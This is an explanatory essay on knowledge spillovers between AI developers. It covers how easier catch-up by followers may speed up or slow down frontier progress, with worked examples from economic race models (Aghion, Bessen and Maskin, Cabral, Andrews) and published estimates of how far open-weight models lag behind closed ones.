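# Knowledge spillovers between AI developers: does easier catch-up speed up or slow down overall progress?

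## What spillovers and catch-up are, and why their effect on progress is disputed

A knowledge spillover is knowledge that one organisation produces at its own expense and others can use without paying the full cost. Spillovers happen quickly among companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A laboratory might spend a year finding a better way to train its models and release a model that uses the method, only for three rivals to have the same method six months later. Users then have four good models instead of one, but it is less clear whether the field as a whole advances faster. The rivals have saved most of a year's searching and can spend that time on something else. However, the laboratory that made the discovery had only six months to profit from it alone, and may spend less on looking for the next one.

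The leader is the developer with the best capability at a given time, and a follower is any developer behind it. The frontier is the best capability that any developer has reached. Catch-up happens when a follower reaches a capability that the leader already had. Aggregate progress is the speed at which the frontier advances. It can slow down while the average capability across developers rises faster, or the reverse.

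In a hypothetical example, one leading developer scores 100 on a capability scale and three followers each score 60. If copying is hard, the leader gains 10 points a year and each follower gains 8. If copying is easy, the followers gain far more, and the leader may gain more or less than 10.

| | Start | Two years on, copying hard | Two years on, copying easy, leader cuts its research | Two years on, copying easy, leader builds on followers' results |
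|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (the frontier) | 100 | 120 | 112 | 124 |
| Each follower | 60 | 76 | 108 | 120 |
| Average of all four | 70 | 87 | 109 | 121 |
| Gap | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, easy copying narrows the gap to 4 points and raises the average well above its level under hard copying. But the frontier ends lower than under hard copying in one case and higher in the other, so you can't tell from the gap alone whether easy copying helped or hurt the frontier.

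Actual measurements have the same limitation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives estimates of how fast the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, is growing. It doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and every 5.5 months for closed models, so the followers are improving faster than the frontier. These estimates don't show how fast the closed models would have improved if their followers had been slower.

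Much of the public argument is about who leads, which is a separate question from how fast AI advances overall. A policy could preserve a lead and still slow progress at the frontier. When Anthropic, one of the leading developers, urged democracies in May 2026 not to make catch-up easier for the Chinese Communist Party, it based its case on which political systems should shape the technology.

### How knowledge moves

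Developers publish papers and code, which their rivals read. Researchers change employers and take their know-how with them. Rivals also reconstruct methods from hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, study it and train it further. The remaining channel for spillovers is theft. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals American algorithmic secrets and finished weights through 2028 but never quite closes a gap of three to six months.

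Sometimes news of a success is enough to help other laboratories catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others work hard to do it too. Knowledge also flows towards the leader. Large laboratories read the academic literature, hire from smaller rivals, and can study open-weight models as easily as anyone else.

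Part of a developer's lead comes from computing power rather than knowledge. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the benchmark scores of 809 language models to their training compute (the amount of computation used to train them), release period and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements common to the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. This is an upper limit on what spillovers contributed, because it covers everything that raised average efficiency, including methods that several developers found independently. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, so a follower that copies a method still needs the chips to run it. The data end in March 2025 and leave out most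 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### How spillovers can change the pace of the frontier

The incentive effect is the change in a developer's research effort when easier catch-up makes a lead shorter and less profitable. Epoch AI, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, notes that if followers could skip the cost of experiments altogether, frontier laboratories would have less reason to do research. The best-known evidence on the size of the problem comes from outside AI. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on American firms to separate the knowledge that other firms gain from one firm's research from the customers they lose to it. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives to identify causal effects. The knowledge gains outweighed the lost business, and the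 return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

Both sides of the dispute can use that result. Spillovers are evidently valuable, which favours having more of them. But a firm that keeps at most half the value its research creates already has too little incentive to do it, and easier copying would reduce that incentive further. Bloom and colleagues measured existing spillovers, so their estimate does not settle what would happen if spillovers increased. Formal models of a race between two firms address that question directly.

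Spillovers also let developers reuse each other's results, which works against the incentive effect. If one developer finds a better way to filter training data, another finds a better way to train on it, and each can use both methods, then both start their next projects with two improvements instead of one. The leader gains too. According to the essay *America First*, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that have since become central to the architecture of American models.

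Easier transfer also reduces duplicated work. Four laboratories that run the same failed experiment do four times the work to learn one thing. The saving so far looks partial, since Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. The reuse effect is the combined gain from building on each other's results and not repeating them. A result that the leader can build on advances the frontier directly, while effort that a follower saves advances it only if the follower puts that effort into something new. The follower may prefer to keep the saving, or even to coast, deliberately staying a little behind because catching up takes less effort than leading.

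Easy copying could also affect exploration, meaning research on approaches whose value is uncertain and which the leader is not pursuing. It could reduce exploration, since a developer that can easily adopt the leader's proven method has less reason to persist with its own. It could also increase exploration, if followers spend less effort reproducing the leader's method and more on neglected branches, lines of research that might advance the frontier but get little effort from leading developers. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect an increase. A failed training run costs a large laboratory many times more than a small one, so leaders tend to stay with recipes they trust, while a shortage of compute pushes others towards risky ideas that might save a lot of it. The examples Epoch AI then cites give this view less support, because modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models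 all came from OpenAI and Google, which had abundant compute.

### Three measures of a lead

Telling whether catch-up has become easier requires measuring the leader's advantage, which can be done in several ways. A lead in ideas consists of the results that the leader has and the follower lacks. Nobody can count these, so analysts use the difference in test scores as a rough substitute. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which is also how long the leader could stop and still be ahead.

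Suppose the leader is at 100 points and has been gaining 20 a year, while the follower is at 80 and gains 10 a year. The leader was at 80 one year ago, so the calendar lag is one year. The follower needs two years to reach 100, so the catch-up time is two years. The calendar lag is the 20-point gap divided by the leader's past speed, while the catch-up time is the same gap divided by the follower's future speed.

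Most published figures give the lag in calendar time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score to the public release of the open model's weights. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The lag then grows by a day each day until the next release. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true frontier is probably further ahead.

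The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Raschka's method gives a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts the same model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one popular index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This difference would be consistent with developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Barry puts the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

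Differences in scores can also mislead, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically. It considers a leader and a follower that both start with compute C. Hardware and algorithms improve for both by a factor g each year, and the leader also multiplies its spending by s each year while the follower's stays flat. After t years the follower has the equivalent of gᵗC and the leader (sg)ᵗC, so the ratio between them grows without limit. The gap on any test with a maximum score still shrinks to zero, because both end up near the maximum. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A narrowing gap in percentage scores may therefore be due entirely to the scale's maximum, and not to copying.

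Catch-up time is harder to establish because it requires a forecast. The essay on Chinese models extended their trend on the Epoch index to the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On that trend, Chinese models as a group would reach this level in March 2027, and the two fastest-improving companies would reach it in late December 2026. American developers could therefore have halted for about five to eight months from mid-July, when Kimi K3 appeared, and kept their lead. The forecast now looks too slow. In early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, which the essay rates about level with Mythos Preview, though this was on Raschka's index rather than Epoch's.

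Such forecasts also assume that followers would keep their pace if the leader stopped. *America First* questions this assumption. If Chinese developers depend on the outputs of public American models, a halt would slow them as well, and catching up would take longer than the trend implies. The author calls this idea speculative and would like someone to measure the dependence. The effect of a halt also depends on what the leader does afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a laboratory that resumes at its old rate, and so has lost part of its lead, with one that jumps back to where it would have been without a pause.

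### Two cars and a common wind

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a writer on AI forecasting, asked whether one AI project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the world even if progress were gradual and many projects shared in it. His argument, which he later retracted, assumed that a lead in ideas behaves like a lead in time. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for every project to use or hoards them for itself. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, so it moves further ahead. Kokotajlo judged that a 30-year lead would have been enough for domination during the Industrial Revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough, and he thought a project could build one up if it kept leaks rare. He pointed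 out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb.

The mistake, as Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was to treat a growing hoard of discoveries as a growing lead in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world.) He pictured two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them widens as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents the case in which all projects hoard all their discoveries. If the leading project instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally and supplied nine tenths of the front car's acceleration. The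 distance between the cars still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically because the car behind now covers that distance much faster.

A leader that is 30 ideas ahead has a three-year lead if its follower gains 10 ideas a year. If shared progress raises the follower's pace to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead to keep its three years. Compute behaves similarly. Epoch AI observes that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. But that gap is a lead of about two years if both sides' effective compute triples each year, and only one year if it grows tenfold each year.

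Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of the original, though he still thought a single company that did 30% of the relevant research might get far enough ahead. A commenter objected that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not speed up as much as the technology, so hoarding should become easier as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it could outweigh the wind. When another commenter asked whether power over rivals depends on the distance rather than the time, he answered "maybe".

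The incentive effect depends on how long a lead lasts, since a developer can charge a premium only until a rival has an equally good model. Faster progress across the field therefore shortens the reward for leading, even if copying has become no easier. It also makes lags measured in days harder to compare across years. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was 71 days behind the frontier at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in 2026. If the frontier moved faster in 2026, the later lag represents a larger gap in capability, which followers had to close in about the same time. Easier copying could explain how they did so, but so could other factors, such as more compute.

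## What a two-firm race model says about easier copying

Easier copying brings followers to the frontier sooner, but it also makes a lead less profitable. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models both effects. Two firms compete in an industry whose technology improves in steps, and a follower must draw level with the leader before it can try to get ahead. Each step lowers a firm's production costs, so a firm that is ahead can earn a good profit, while two level firms undercut each other and earn less.

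In most earlier growth models, outsiders with no profits to lose made all the innovations. Easier imitation slowed growth in these models because it shortened the time an innovator could profit. A firm already in the market instead compares what it would earn after innovating with what it earns now. If a rival has just caught up, the firm's current profit is small, so it has a lot to gain from getting ahead again. Economists call this motive the escape-competition effect.

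### The simplest version

Suppose the firms are never more than one step apart. When they are level, each makes its next advance at an average rate of n per year, so one of them gets ahead after 1/(2n) years on average. The firm that is ahead then waits. The follower closes the gap at a rate of c per year, which takes 1/c years on average, and the firms are level again. This cycle raises the frontier by one step and takes 1/(2n) + 1/c years, so the speed of the frontier in steps per year is

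2nc / (2n + c).

If n and c are both 0.5, the firms are level for an average of one year, and then one leads for an average of two. The frontier rises one step every three years, or 0.33 steps a year. If easier copying raises c to 2, the lead lasts half a year on average, the cycle takes a year and a half, and the frontier's speed doubles to 0.67 steps a year. Progress is faster because the follower's catch-up ends the leader's wait and both firms return to work on the next step, although catching up does not itself move the frontier.

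This calculation holds n at 0.5, even though a lead is worth less now that it lasts half a year instead of two years. If the firms respond by cutting n to 0.2, they take two and a half years to break the tie, which returns the cycle to three years and the speed to 0.33. If they cut n to 0.1, the speed falls to 0.18, well below the original 0.33.

When copying is already easy, a smaller cut in research is enough to cancel the benefit of making it easier still. If n starts at 0.5 and c rises from 0.5 to 2, n can fall by up to 60% before the frontier moves more slowly than it did originally. Raising c again from 2 to 8, with n still at 0.5, increases the frontier's speed only from 0.67 to 0.89, and a 27% fall in n would cancel that gain. However quickly followers copy, the frontier cannot move faster than 2n, the rate at which it advances when the two firms are level.

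### How much research the firms give up

In the full model, the firms choose their research effort to maximise their expected profits, so n is a result and not an assumption. The rate of catch-up, c, has two parts, which are the follower's own research and a rate of free copying, h, that costs the follower nothing. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, derived exact formulas for a version in which firms give future profits the same weight as present ones and the cost of research rises with the square of its rate. Each level firm's research rate is

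n = √(h² + 2G) − h,

where G is the extra profit per year from being one step ahead instead of level. The follower's own research rate is √(h² + n² + 2P) − h − n, where P is the leader's yearly profit. If level firms earn nothing and a leader earns 0.5 a year, G and P are both 0.5, and the formulas give these results:

| Free copying (h) | Research by each level firm (n) | Follower's own research | Total rate of catch-up (c) | Speed of the frontier |
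|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.23 |

The frontier speeds up by about a third as the rate of free copying rises from 0 to 1. It slows down as copying rises further, and at a rate of 4 it is slower than with no free copying. Firms that are level with each other cut their research in every row, even those where the frontier speeds up. A fall in a leading developer's research effort would therefore not by itself show that spillovers were slowing the field.

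The follower also stops doing nearly all of its own research, because free copying lets it catch up anyway. It can't redirect that effort in this model, which has only one ladder and no choice between safe and risky research.

Aghion, Harris and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds whenever firms can be at most one step apart. A little free copying always raises growth, but growth falls towards zero as copying becomes instantaneous.

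### A leader that keeps going

Much of the benefit of copying in these examples comes from the assumption that a leader stops innovating when it is ahead. Aghion, Harris and colleagues justify this assumption for very large innovations, where a one-step lead already brings almost the maximum profit. In the 2005 version, a follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances again, so a second step would gain the leader nothing. Neither justification fits AI well, because leading laboratories keep training new models while they are ahead, and their followers don't receive the previous method automatically.

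Suppose instead that the leader continues to advance at a rate of m per year, and that a successful follower closes the whole gap, however large it has become. The firms are level for a fraction c/(2n + c) of the time. The frontier moves at 2n during that time and at m during the rest, which gives an average speed of

2n(c + m) / (2n + c).

If the leader keeps the rate of 0.5 it had when the firms were level, the speed is 0.67 when c is 0.5 and 0.83 when c is 2. Easier copying therefore adds 25% to the speed, compared with 100% when the leader waited. The gain is also easier to lose. It disappears if n and m both fall by 23%, and if both fall to 0.2, the speed drops to 0.37, little more than half of the 0.67 before copying became easier.

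Easier copying speeds up the frontier only if a leader advances more slowly than two level firms do together. If m equals 2n, the two speeds are the same, and easier copying adds nothing even if neither firm cuts research. If m is higher, easier copying slows the frontier. The firms in the model are identical, so a follower that catches up doubles the number of equally capable firms at the frontier. In AI, a follower might have a tenth of the leader's compute, and its catching up would then add much less to frontier progress unless the leader worked harder in response.

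Aghion, Harris and colleagues also let leaders keep innovating and build leads of any length. When each innovation is very small, a leader does about as much research as a level firm, so an industry with two level firms advances about twice as fast as one with a leader and a follower. For larger innovations they solved the model numerically, using a baseline that roughly matched the post-war American economy, with growth of 2% a year and research spending of 2.5% of national income. Level firms did more research than leaders, and in most cases growth rose and then fell as copying became easier.

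The exception is when customers see the two firms' products as almost perfect substitutes and innovations are not too large. In that case, easier copying reduces growth from the start. This could matter for AI, because a customer who can switch between two equally good models by changing a line of code has little reason to pay extra for either.

The same paper considers a leader that hides an innovation so that its follower cannot learn from the product. Hiding can be profitable, but only once the leader is more than one step ahead. Allowing it did not change the paper's conclusions about growth. In AI, a leader that far ahead would have a reason to keep its best model private.

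A leader may also keep innovating to discourage its follower. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) assumes that innovation costs a follower more the further behind it is, because it has more to learn and more of the leader's patents to get around. A follower that is two steps behind gives up, and the leader then has no reason to continue. Leaders work hard while the race is close, but their success leaves more industries in which nobody innovates. In this model, the loss from those stalled industries always outweighs the gain from the leaders' effort, so an economy with hard-working leaders can grow more slowly than one in which only followers innovate. Copying might speed up growth in such an economy if it kept followers within reach.

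Piazza and Zheng also looked at American firms that led research-intensive industries at some point between 1962 and 2018. Once a firm had a clear lead, such as a market share above 50% or at least ten years in front, its research effort fell as its advantage grew. This is some evidence that secure leaders slow down. Few AI developers have had a lead that secure, and none has held one for ten years.

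### When a firm gains from being copied

In the step-by-step model, both firms work through the same series of improvements, so a follower that catches up adds effort but no ideas of its own. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) instead assume that firms take different approaches and that each invention makes the next one possible. Their example is spreadsheets, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. Under these conditions, a firm can earn more if a rival copies it.

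Suppose a firm working alone has a 60% chance of making each new invention, and the sequence ends if it fails. It can expect to make 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 inventions, and it keeps their full value. Now suppose a rival copies every invention and also works on the next one, with an independent 60% chance of success. The chance that at least one firm succeeds is 84%, so the expected number of inventions rises to 0.84/0.16 = 5.25. If the firms share the value equally, the original firm can expect the value of about 2.6 inventions instead of 1.5. If only one invention were possible, copying would hurt the original firm, because its expected share would fall from 0.6 to 0.42 of the invention's value.

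These figures leave out research costs, but they show where Bessen and Maskin's condition comes from. Let p₁ be the chance of success with one firm and p₂ the chance with two. If the firms share the value equally and inventions are valuable enough, a firm gains from having an imitator when

p₂ > 2p₁ / (1 + p₁).

In the example, the original firm gains from being copied only if p₂ is above 75%. Two firms with independent approaches exceed that, but if their approaches overlapped so much that p₂ was only 70%, the original firm would lose. It would also lose if competition left it with less than about 29% of the value of each invention. The imitator also has to do its own research, because a rival that does none takes a share of the profits without making the next invention any more likely. This is why Bessen and Maskin's result requires high-value inventions to be common enough that both firms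 find research worthwhile.

The firm's gain also depends heavily on the assumption that a failure ends the sequence. In AI research, a failed experiment usually only delays the next advance. In that case, if a second firm doubles the rate of inventions and takes half the value of each, the original firm earns the same as it would alone. The field advances twice as fast, but the original firm has no particular reason to welcome the copying.

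Bessen and Maskin argue more broadly that the case for patents is weaker when inventions build on each other than when each stands alone. Strong patents prevent copying, so they can also prevent a rival from making the next invention. Licensing, the usual answer to this problem, can fail because the patent holder doesn't know the rival's research costs. A holder who knew them would want to sell a licence to any rival whose follow-on work was worth doing. Without that knowledge, a low fee would bring in every rival but give up income from those with low costs. The holder may therefore set a high fee that leaves the others out, and some valuable research never happens.

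Firms may still need some protection from copying. If anyone could enter the market and copy instantly, revenue would fall to zero and firms would have no incentive to invent. The model avoids this outcome by limiting the number of firms, on the grounds that entry takes investment in specialised skills or equipment. The cost of compute may similarly limit entry among AI developers.

Bessen and Maskin cite American software as evidence. Court decisions in the 1980s and 1990s greatly strengthened patent protection for programs. If stronger protection encouraged research, the firms that obtained the most software patents should have done more of it, but they reduced their research spending relative to sales. However, most of these firms made computers and electronics, so their spending is weak evidence about software research as a whole. The ratio can also fall because sales grow.

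### Looking for the pattern in company data

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested a closely related prediction about how innovation changes as competition between firms gets stronger, using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies from the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition by profit margins, treating an industry with lower average margins as more competitive. Their main analysis adjusted for permanent differences between the 17 industries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

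Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. The peak was close to the median level of competition, where average margins were about 5%. Innovation can also affect margins, for example if a successful inventor drives out its rivals, so the researchers used changes in competition that came from government policy, including the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European Single Market and action by the British competition authority. The curve had a similar shape. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

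The technology gaps between firms also fit the model. Gaps were wider in more competitive industries, as expected if evenly matched firms innovate to escape competition. Where firms were closer in technology, patenting was higher at any given level of competition, and the inverted U was steeper.

The British evidence is about competition, which the model treats separately from copying. More competition reduces what two level firms earn, while easier copying lets a follower draw level sooner. The results support the idea that close rivals push each other to innovate, but they do not test whether growth rises and then falls as copying gets easier, because the study did not measure how easy copying was.

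The statistical result has held up in one careful reanalysis. The original analysis fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere even if the true relationship only flattens out. Gelman (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, using a curve that could flatten, keep rising or turn down. He found a probability of over 99% that the curve rises and then falls. This finding assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and he still doubted that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

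American data have not shown the same pattern. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied publicly traded US manufacturers. He also used citation-weighted patents and profit margins, with exchange-rate movements as the outside source of changes in competition. Innovation fell slightly as competition increased, and this result held under many alternative specifications. Liebman and Reynolds (2018), in *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection*, note that other studies have found both positive and negative relationships between competition and innovation.

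Hashmi's falling curve is consistent with the step-by-step model. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues showed that the model's curve can rise throughout, fall throughout or change direction in the middle, depending on the size of a leader's profit and the ease of copying. Because all three shapes are possible, the model cannot predict the effect of more competition in a new industry such as AI without good estimates of those quantities.

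### When copying gets harder

The American economy may be an example of the opposite change. Since about 1980, it has become less dynamic by several measures. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates trace this mainly to slower diffusion of knowledge from the most productive firms to those behind them. In their model, competing firms within each sector can be close together or far apart in productivity. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, they started the model from conditions like those of 1980 and examined corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market, and knowledge diffusion as possible causes of the decline.

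The proposed mechanism is the escape-competition effect in reverse. When followers learn less from leaders, the gap between them widens and leaders face less pressure. Akcigit and Ates (2020) argue that leaders then have less incentive to experiment and innovate. On this account, making copying harder can reduce research by the firms it protects.

The support for this is mostly indirect. Akcigit and Ates infer that diffusion has declined because, of the changes they test in their model, that one best reproduces the trends in the data. A cause the model leaves out could have produced similar trends. They also present separate evidence from patents. Patenting has become more concentrated among the firms that already hold the most patents, and it has changed, especially since 2000, in ways that suggest market leaders use patents heavily to keep knowledge from spreading. This fits their explanation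 but doesn't measure how much followers learn.

Even if they are right about the United States, AI developers may be in a different position. Open-weight models have short lags, which suggests that knowledge already moves quickly between developers. In the worked example, the frontier moves more slowly when free copying is at 0 or 4 than when it is at 1. More diffusion could therefore help an economy that has too little of it but hurt an industry where knowledge already spreads quickly.

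## The argument that followers who catch up cheaply will explore neglected branches

The step-by-step model has only one line of research, so a follower cannot put the effort it saves by copying into another. Real developers can choose between many, which leads to an argument that easier catch-up speeds up progress at the frontier even when it makes the leader cut back on research.

The argument has five steps. First, catching up gets cheaper. Second, the follower keeps its research budget the same, which frees people and computing power. Third, it spends part of the saving on neglected branches. Fourth, its findings reach the other developers through the same channels that made catching up cheap. Fifth, these findings add more to the frontier than the leader's cut in research takes away.

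Different sources make parts of this argument. In *ankitmaloo's shortform*, a LessWrong post about whether there was room for another AI laboratory, ankitmaloo argues that a major breakthrough answers one question and raises ten new ones. A single laboratory would not work on all ten at once, so new laboratories form to work on one each, and ankitmaloo has a feeling that this is faster. Epoch AI argues that a follower that avoids some research costs by copying is in a better position to overtake the frontier later with its own ideas, because those costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

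Another forum post, *A small observation about the AI arms race*, suggests why the finds might be valuable to everyone. In its scenario, the top developers stop publishing, keep their secrets well, and pool what they know only later. Their combined insights might then be enough to train much better models than any of them could train alone. Developers that shared everything from the start might never have built up such different insights.

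### A break-even calculation

Suppose a follower has a research budget of 100 units a year and needs 80 to keep pace with the leader. Copying then gets easier, so keeping pace takes only 40. The follower spends 10 of the 40 units it saves on neglected branches and the other 30 on adapting the leader's methods for its own customers, which doesn't advance the frontier. The leader has a budget of 200 units and cuts its research by 20 because a lead is now worth less.

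The field has lost 20 units of work at the frontier and gained 10 units of exploration. Each unit of exploration therefore has to add twice as much to the frontier as each unit the leader cut, just to break even. The requirement changes a lot with the two shares, as this table shows:

| Share of the saving that goes into exploration | Leader cuts 5% | Leader cuts 10% | Leader cuts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
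| 10% (4 units) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 25% (10 units) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% (20 units) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% (40 units) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

If four followers each explored a different branch with 10 units, the requirement would fall from 2 to 0.5. But with a single follower, it would double to 4 if only half the value of that follower's finds ever reached the frontier.

Whether exploration can be worth twice as much per unit of effort depends on why the leader neglected the branch. The leader may already have put so much effort into its main approach that further work there adds little. If a branch's contribution grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, cutting the leader's effort from 200 to 180 units lowers its contribution from 14.1 to 13.4, a loss of about 0.7. Ten units spent on an untouched branch of equal promise would add 3.2, more than four times the loss, so even a branch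 with a quarter of the promise would be worth exploring. But if the leader examined the branch and correctly concluded that it had no promise, the ten units would add nothing.

Epoch AI points out that some inventions, including the Transformer design behind most modern language models, save more compute the larger the training run. A small follower's discovery could therefore be worth more to a large leader than to the follower. But it often takes large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale, and a small follower can run fewer of them. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute will find new methods much faster than those with a lot, and thinks the opposite is more likely.

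### Followers that gamble because they are behind

Several economic models suggest that a follower explores because it is losing, so helping it catch up would remove its reason to explore. Cabral (2003), *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race in which each player chooses between a safe and a risky way of moving forward. Under some conditions, the leader plays safe and the follower takes risks. An earlier paper on patent races, *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, also found that a follower tends to prefer a risky path to a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

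A follower's gamble on a neglected branch can help the field even if it is no better for the follower, on average, than a safe choice. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and will reach 110 next year, while the follower is at 80. The follower can gain 10 points safely, or take a 10% chance of gaining 100 and otherwise gain nothing, so either choice gains it 10 points on average. The safe choice takes it to 90 and leaves the frontier at 110. The gamble has a 10% chance of taking it to 180, 70 points above the leader, so it adds 7 points to the frontier on average.

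If copying first brings the follower up to 100, the same gamble adds 9 points to the frontier on average, because a success would take the follower to 200. The gamble is worth more to the field than before, but the follower has less reason to take it. If it plays safe, it reaches 110 together with the leader and adds nothing to the frontier.

Cabral's earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), is closer to the exploration argument because each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses only which path to follow. In his example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor. If both test the same ceramic, it will work for both or for neither, so the follower cannot close the gap. The follower therefore wants to try something different, even if it is somewhat less promising. The leader would rather copy the follower, as the boat in front does in a two-boat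 sailing race.

For example, suppose the better path has a 50% chance of success and the other has 45%. If both firms take the better path, the chance of an advance is 50%. If they take different paths, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72.5%. The follower, on the weaker path, has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 27.5% chance of losing one, so on average it falls further behind. If its discoveries spread to everyone, the field benefits from the follower taking the weaker path, even though doing so slightly worsens the follower's average position.

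The follower takes a different path only because it can't catch up by doing the same as the leader. If copying were easy, it would close the gap whichever path it took. When one path is much better than the other, both firms take it, so an AI developer that was behind would not leave an approach that was clearly working best. Cabral also thought that races with more than two firms would be more complicated, and AI has many developers.

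In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016), a follower explores because learning the usual approach has become too expensive. It can pass the leader in one jump with either of two kinds of research. "Standard" research costs more the further behind the follower is, because the follower must first acquire the leader's knowledge and skills. "Crazy" research is less likely to succeed for the same effort, but its cost does not depend on the gap. The follower switches to crazy research once the gap is large enough.

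Andrews gives the example of Bednorz and Müller, two physicists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected organic compounds to become superconducting at higher temperatures than other materials. Neither physicist was an expert on organic compounds, and learning the field would have taken a long time. They instead tried perovskites, a class of oxides that seemed to have little chance of working, and found one that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record.

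Cheap catch-up could prevent such a switch. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attempt at standard research costs 20 units plus 10 for every step the follower is behind, and succeeds half the time. A success then costs an average of 40 units plus 20 per step. An attempt at crazy research costs 12 units and succeeds one time in ten, so a success costs an average of 120. The follower switches to crazy research when it is more than four steps behind. If easier copying halves the extra cost per step, the follower switches only when it is more than eight steps behind. A follower six steps behind would then stay with standard research, although it would have switched before copying became easier.

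This calculation leaves out how the firms respond to each other, which Andrews examined in simulations. In one, he made standard research cheaper by the same proportion for both firms, however far apart they were. Followers that were far behind then put less effort into crazy research, partly because a firm that regained the lead could expect to lose it sooner. When he made standard research cheaper only for firms that were leading or level, followers put slightly more effort into crazy research, because leading had become more attractive. Andrews notes that different costs could reverse the first result.

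Other models make the effect of easy catch-up less certain. In Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* (2007), players choose how risky their moves are but not how fast they advance on average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a simple condition, both players also take risks when neither is far ahead. If that condition holds, copying that keeps two firms close together could lead both to take risks.

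A follower can also be too far behind to gamble. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), a follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead, but shortly before that point it takes risks no matter how poor the odds. Easier catch-up might stop a follower that is only moderately behind from gambling, but it might also stop one that is further behind from dropping out.

### Spare resources or failure

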